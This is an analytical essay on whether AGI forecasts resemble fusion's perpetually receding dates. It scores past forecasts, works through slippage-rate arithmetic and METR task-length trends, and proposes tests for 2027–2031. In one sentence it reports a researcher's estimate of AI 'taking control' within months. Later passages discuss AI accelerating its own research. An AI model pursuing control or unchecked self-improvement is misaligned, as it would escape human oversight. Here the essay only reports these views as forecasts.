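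| Date of forecast | Milestone | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence | 2027 (most likely year) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The three middle rows are Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the best human team without AI.

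The automated coder's date moved more than a year earlier in three months, a slippage rate of about −5. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give the reasons. They rely heavily on measurements by METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a person would need. If that length keeps doubling at a steady pace,

wait = doubling time × log₂(length needed / current length).

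The length that AI could handle with 80 per cent reliability reached about three hours in April 2026. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the formula gives these waits:

| Task length an automated coder needs | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 5.0 years |
| 3 years | 4 months | 3.7 years |
| 1 year | 4 months | 3.1 years |

Kokotajlo moved from the assumptions in the top row to those in the bottom row. New measurements supported the faster doubling time, but he cut the required task length from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. His actual estimate was shorter than three years because the group's model also lets progress speed up. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated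 coder, or whether any does. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The largest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused some 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). That was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario, and they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

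Other people revised their dates in the same fortnight, though many sceptics did not change their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking control within 6 to 12 months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the news in a defence magazine.

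### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Most AGI forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived, so the best available test is how well people predicted smaller steps. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and in October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
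| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

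Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests, but still greatly underestimated progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. He attributes much of his own error to doubt about whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last. Energy modellers made a similar mistake about the cost of solar power.

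By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. AI still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people, so high-level machine intelligence has not arrived.

Some forecasts proved too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts and counts four as misses, including these two. The sample is very small, however, and the anonymous site tracks only the "loudest" predictions.

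Early progress was also slower than the 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. If each calendar year brings 0.65 of a year of planned progress, the slippage rate is 0.35, close to SPARC's 0.4 and well below ITER's. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

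Forecasts that extended a measured trend have done fairly well, as they did in Mullins's older sample. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extrapolated test scores had long expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026, AI systems were making large profits on prediction markets.

### Insiders and outsiders

People with a stake in AI give earlier dates than others, as we would expect if optimism distorts forecasts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that 91 per cent of the company's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, but only 5 per cent of American workers think the same about theirs.

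Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

This gap alone does not prove that insiders are biased, because they also see new models before anyone else. In Todd's comparison, the company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than the public's. The leaders' errors were small but still in the direction that helps them raise money, so bias and better information may both explain the gap.

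### Forecasters who read the same report

Sarma and colleagues argue that the move to earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifted the same way. This agreement would be more convincing if the sources were independent, but forecasters read one another's work and react to the same product launches. In November 2026, many of them reacted to a single METR report.

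Statisticians have a simple way to discount agreement of this kind. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten commentators with a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2 independent ones. Even the 1,714 survey answers would count as about ten if their correlation were only 0.1.

A large revision is also evidence against the forecast it replaces. If forecasters expect that next year they will consider AGI by 2040 more likely, they should raise their estimate now. The change from 2060 to 2047 is therefore stronger evidence that the 2022 survey was weak than that the 2023 survey was accurate, especially since researchers later misjudged the mathematics milestone by decades.

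The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later, which is healthier than moving in only one direction, but a change of a year or more within three months shows how little evidence it takes to shift them. Its November forecast can at least be checked sooner than Simon's, which took 20 years to prove wrong, because it predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

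## Whether the fusion comparison fits artificial general intelligence

Many critics think they can judge the latest AGI forecasts before the end of 2027, because they have watched other technologies stay a few years away for decades. The World of Weird Things blog post *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) repeats the joke that fusion is always 20 years away, calls it "harsh but fair", and applies it to AGI.

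### The critics' argument

Pieced together from several writers, the argument runs like this:

1. People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the dates that have passed were wrong.
2. The predicted date stays at a convenient distance, near enough to attract money and too far off to check.
3. The people who give early dates profit from them.
4. Present dates therefore deserve a heavy discount.

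Few critics make every step of the argument. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, focuses on the convenience of a distant goal and on the profits. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilization at some vague later time, which keeps investors' attention "fixed on an ever-receding technological horizon", whereas ordinary hype centers on a product and fades when the product disappoints. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes the industry for presenting AGI as the next step after language models "albeit with little proof".

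When a reader suggested in 2026 that technologies now spread faster than they used to, the roboticist Rodney Brooks relied on history in his reply in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, writing, "There is no reason to assume that this time is different." Gary Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)".

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) that the latest systems had "kind of revived" talk of approaching AGI. Her main objection, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), is that researchers lack good methods for measuring what these systems can do.

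### An argument from resources

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the state of the two fields rather than past forecasts. According to its writer, physicists understood the laws behind fusion and agreed on a design, and a worldwide consortium was spending tens of billions of dollars to build it. AI researchers had no agreed theory, most of them doubted that existing designs would work at any size, and their largest projects cost tens of millions. The writer concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion, and put the chance of fusion reaching "positive energy" by 2035 at less than 50%.

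The post seems to date from about 2020, and the difference in spending has since narrowed greatly. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models alone cost $10 billion to develop. Private fusion companies had raised about $14 billion in total by July 2026.

Knowing the laws of physics also helped fusion less than the post implies, because early researchers still could not calculate how fast plasma would leak. One reader replied with the example of Hitler's planned railway across Europe, with tracks three metres apart. Nobody built it, even though it needed no dramatic new technology, whereas smartphones arrived without any such plan.

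Doubts persist about whether current AI designs can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that larger language models will not solve six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. If AGI depends on six discoveries in basic science, nobody can set a schedule for achieving it.

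But the post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to defend now. In early 2025 leading models scored below 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the test's levels. That is evidence of generalization and of learning from few examples, at least within the test. It provides little evidence about continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after release.

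### Failed dates

Most of the early dates predicted for human-level AI passed without it, although lists of failed predictions leave out everyone who expected it to take longer. More recently, most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress.

The critics' correct predictions are less informative than they look. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and notes that AGI did not arrive that year. If AGI arrived in 2030, someone who had predicted every January since 1950 that it would not arrive that year would have been right 80 times out of 81 without knowing anything about AI.

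Brooks has a related advantage because he words many of his predictions as "no earlier than" a given year, so a technology that never arrives can't prove him wrong. His remaining dates could still be proved wrong by an early arrival, such as a robot in the 2030s that convincingly matches a dog. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he expects no AI with the continuous existence of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

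### A horizon that stays convenient

Belsunces Gonçalves lists dates from several company leaders as evidence that the forecast arrival of AGI keeps moving later. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These forecasts come from different people and describe different milestones, so the differences between them don't show that any date moved.

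Tracking one person's forecasts over time is a better test. Shane Legg's date has barely moved since 2011. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, or about 2031. His date may have slipped by a year in under twelve months, or he may just have been using a round number.

The date predicted in surveys of AI researchers has moved earlier since 2016, which does not fit the critics' description. A forecast of one or two years is also inconvenient for a promoter who wants to avoid being checked, but short forecasts can recede too. For more than four years, Elon Musk kept saying that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

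Critics contradict themselves when they say that promises about AGI are "nearly impossible to verify", as Belsunces Gonçalves writes, and also that those promises have a long record of failure. The two complaints apply to different kinds of statement. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, while OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit "all of humanity" has no deadline to miss.

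### Profits from early dates

Promoters of AGI do gain financially. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 with the stated aim of paying for AGI research. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that changes in predicted dates "often reflect funding cycles", but his paper is theoretical, relies on selected statements, and does not compare the dates with the funding rounds. Someone could test the claim by checking whether each company's forecasts move earlier in the months before it raises money.

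Even a clear link between forecasters' motives and their forecasts would show only which way a forecast probably errs. The size of the error also depends on the technology. Fusion and AI companies have the same reason to promise early dates, but several fusion companies are years late, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic in the forecasts that have come due.

### How the two fields differ

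| | Fusion power | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Electricity on the grid | No agreed definition or test |
| Physical requirements | Known since 1955 | Unknown |
| Time between attempts | Decades for the largest machines | Months |
| Products along the way | No electricity sold yet | OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $100 billion a year between them |
| Spending | About $14 billion in private companies, plus public projects such as ITER | About $10 billion for one family of models |
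| Speeds up its own research | No | Yes, by a disputed amount |

Fusion has a clearer target than artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its requirements are better known. This makes progress in fusion easier to judge, but that progress has still been slow. AI researchers don't know how much computing power or training AGI needs, so their forecast dates could be much too early or much too late. They do have a working example of general intelligence in the human brain, which is small and runs at body temperature. Fusion occurs naturally in stars, but they hold their fuel together with gravity that no power plant can reproduce.

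AI developers can learn by trial and error much faster than fusion researchers can. JET set the tokamak record for gain in 1997, and ITER does not expect to start its main experiments until 2039. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models by late November 2026.

Brooks warns against judging a technology by its fastest phase. In his account, a new idea takes 10 to 20 years or more to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A rush of work then follows, with major refinements every six months or so. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, settled on a dominant version in 1960, and needed until 2012 to make large neural networks beat other methods at labelling images. If another long search comes next, the present pace of progress is little help in predicting when it will end.

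Brooks adds at least 20 years for most software to spread, and more than 50 for a technology to reshape the economy. A forecast of AGI has to include these periods if its definition requires AI to have taken over nearly all intellectual work. Under many definitions, however, a system only has to be able to do that work, so it would count as AGI on the day it first ran in a laboratory. Similarly, a fusion reactor can reach breakeven decades before anyone sells its electricity.

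AI companies get revenue and regular reports of failures from their customers, while a fusion company gets neither before its first plant. Marcus objects that the leading AI companies have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic, and that many studies find little return for their customers. Without profits, AI companies do depend on investors, but those investors can look at what customers pay, while investors in fusion have to rely on forecasts.

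### AI that speeds up AI research

A tokamak produces data for the next tokamak but does not help to build it. An AI model can write code, run experiments and look for errors in its successor. If this speeds up research by a factor s, a wait of h years estimated at the old pace shrinks to h / s. In terms of the formula for the true wait, the slippage rate is

R = 1 − s.

With no speed-up, s is 1 and the date holds. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic gives R = −0.7, and would turn five years into about three. (A forecast that already assumes a speed-up should not get this reduction twice.)

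Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

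Both statements could be true. If each advance takes 20 per cent more work than the one before, and AI makes researchers 20 per cent more productive over the same period, progress continues at a steady rate. AI is then a major factor without speeding up progress, because progress would have slowed without it. The pace may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more generous in an interview than his company was in its report. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it cites measurements.

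Some people who doubt that AI self-improvement will cause an explosion of progress are optimistic about other technologies. Naam (2026) argues the sceptical side in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, and he foresaw cheap solar power long before most people did.

### Declaring AGI early or postponing it forever

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

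The critics' best reply is that as long as nobody agrees on what AGI is, promoters can declare it achieved whenever that suits them, or keep promising something greater. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan described this habit in an interview (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*): "AI wasn't enough, so they started talking about AGI". He added that the word is now "superintelligence".

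Test results don't settle whether the comparison fits. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a different, stronger OpenAI model, so it is not evidence about Astra.

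Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a scale that compares AI with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult, and "expert AGI" has to match the top 10 per cent. According to Todd, the 2025 update of their paper put existing systems one step below "competent". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly chose a financial test of at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check that easily, but a company might earn that much without AGI, or build AGI and lose money.

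Sceptics can also change what counts as success. Brooks does not regard Waymo's taxis as the driverless service that people promised, because remote staff can give the cars instructions. He has a point about the original promise, but he has relaxed his own standard and will count such services towards his prediction about 50 American cities. Some suspicion is reasonable, as Mitchell shows with the example of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse got its answers right by reading unconscious cues from its questioners.

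Changing the definition of AGI can produce almost any slippage rate. Suppose a company predicts in 2025 that AI will be able to do all office work by 2031, then announces in 2026 that an existing model is AGI. The forecast date has moved five years earlier in one year, a rate of −5, though the company has learned nothing new about office work. A critic who insists that AGI also needs a skilful robot body, and expects one in 2045, gets a rate of 14 from the same 2031 forecast.

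Fusion companies redefine milestones too, as Helion did, but measuring a plant's electricity output would eventually settle whether it had succeeded. The nearest equivalent for AGI is a fixed list of tasks. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks in a challenge about what AI could do by the end of 2027, and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general ability. By Marcus's count, no system had solved more than four by the end of 2025, and perhaps none had solved any.

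### Working out the discount

Suppose a forecaster says at the end of 2026 that AGI, by some fixed definition, is five years away. The true wait is 5 / (1 − R) years.

| Where the slippage rate comes from | R | True wait (years) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a first fusion plant | 0.75 | 20 | 2046 |
| Forecasts of commercial fusion plants | 0.57 | 12 | 2038 |
| First year of the *AI 2027* scenario, as first graded | 0.35 | 8 | 2034 |
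| The date holds | 0 | 5 | 2031 |
| Surveys of AI researchers, 2016–2023 | −1.9 | 2 | 2028 |

People who accept the same five-year forecast and the same arithmetic can still disagree by 18 years, because the choice of R determines the answer. Choosing R amounts to choosing a reference class for AGI. Critics group AGI with technologies that people have promised for decades, and expect its date to slip as fusion's did, while forecasters group it with technologies that have a measured record of rapid improvement, such as solar panels.

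Neither choice has strong numerical support. The fusion trends are not statistically significant, the survey rate depends mostly on a single jump, and the *AI 2027* rate covers only one year.

The two camps may disagree less than it seems from their arguments. Benjamin Todd's rule is to read "six months" from a company leader as six to 18 months. At the upper end the wait triples, a slippage rate of 0.67, which is between the two fusion rates. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, a leader's "five years" would mean five to 15.

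A reader who can't choose between two rates should average the waits they imply. With even odds on R = 0.75 and R = 0, the average wait is 12.5 years. Averaging the rates gives R = 0.375 and a wait of eight years, which is too short because high rates lengthen the wait much more than low ones shorten it.

Forecasts vary too much to show quickly how fast the predicted date is slipping. At R = 0.75, the date moves nine months later each year, but some forecasters have changed their dates by a year or more within three months. If each published date has a random error of about a year, the difference between two of them has a typical error of 1.4 years. The slippage would take almost four years to reach twice that size, and by then a five-year forecast would be nearly due.

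### Tests for both sides

Specific events can separate the two views sooner.

| By | Result that favours the forecasters | Result that favours the critics |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI completes at least eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | It completes four or fewer |
| End of 2027 | An AI company would choose AI alone over its best human research team | Forecasters move this milestone to 2029 or later |
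| End of 2028 | Laboratories measure faster progress than extra computing power and staff can explain | Progress stays steady or slows |
| End of 2028 | A new survey with the same questions still gives 2047 or earlier for machines that can do every task | The survey gives 2050 or later |
| End of 2031 | AI can do most intellectual jobs as well as the people who hold them | Forecasters still say about five years |

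The task list is probably the best of these tests, since a sceptic and a more optimistic researcher wrote it together. The survey is the weakest, because respondents may simply be reacting to the latest model.

A fall in investment would make all these results harder to interpret. In the six months to 13 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 29 per cent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 54 per cent. Marcus thinks the bubble is bursting, though he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. If companies have to cut their spending and AGI then arrives late, forecasters could blame a lack of money, as fusion researchers have done since the 1980s. They could prevent that argument by stating now how much spending their dates assume, as the American fusion planners did in 1976.
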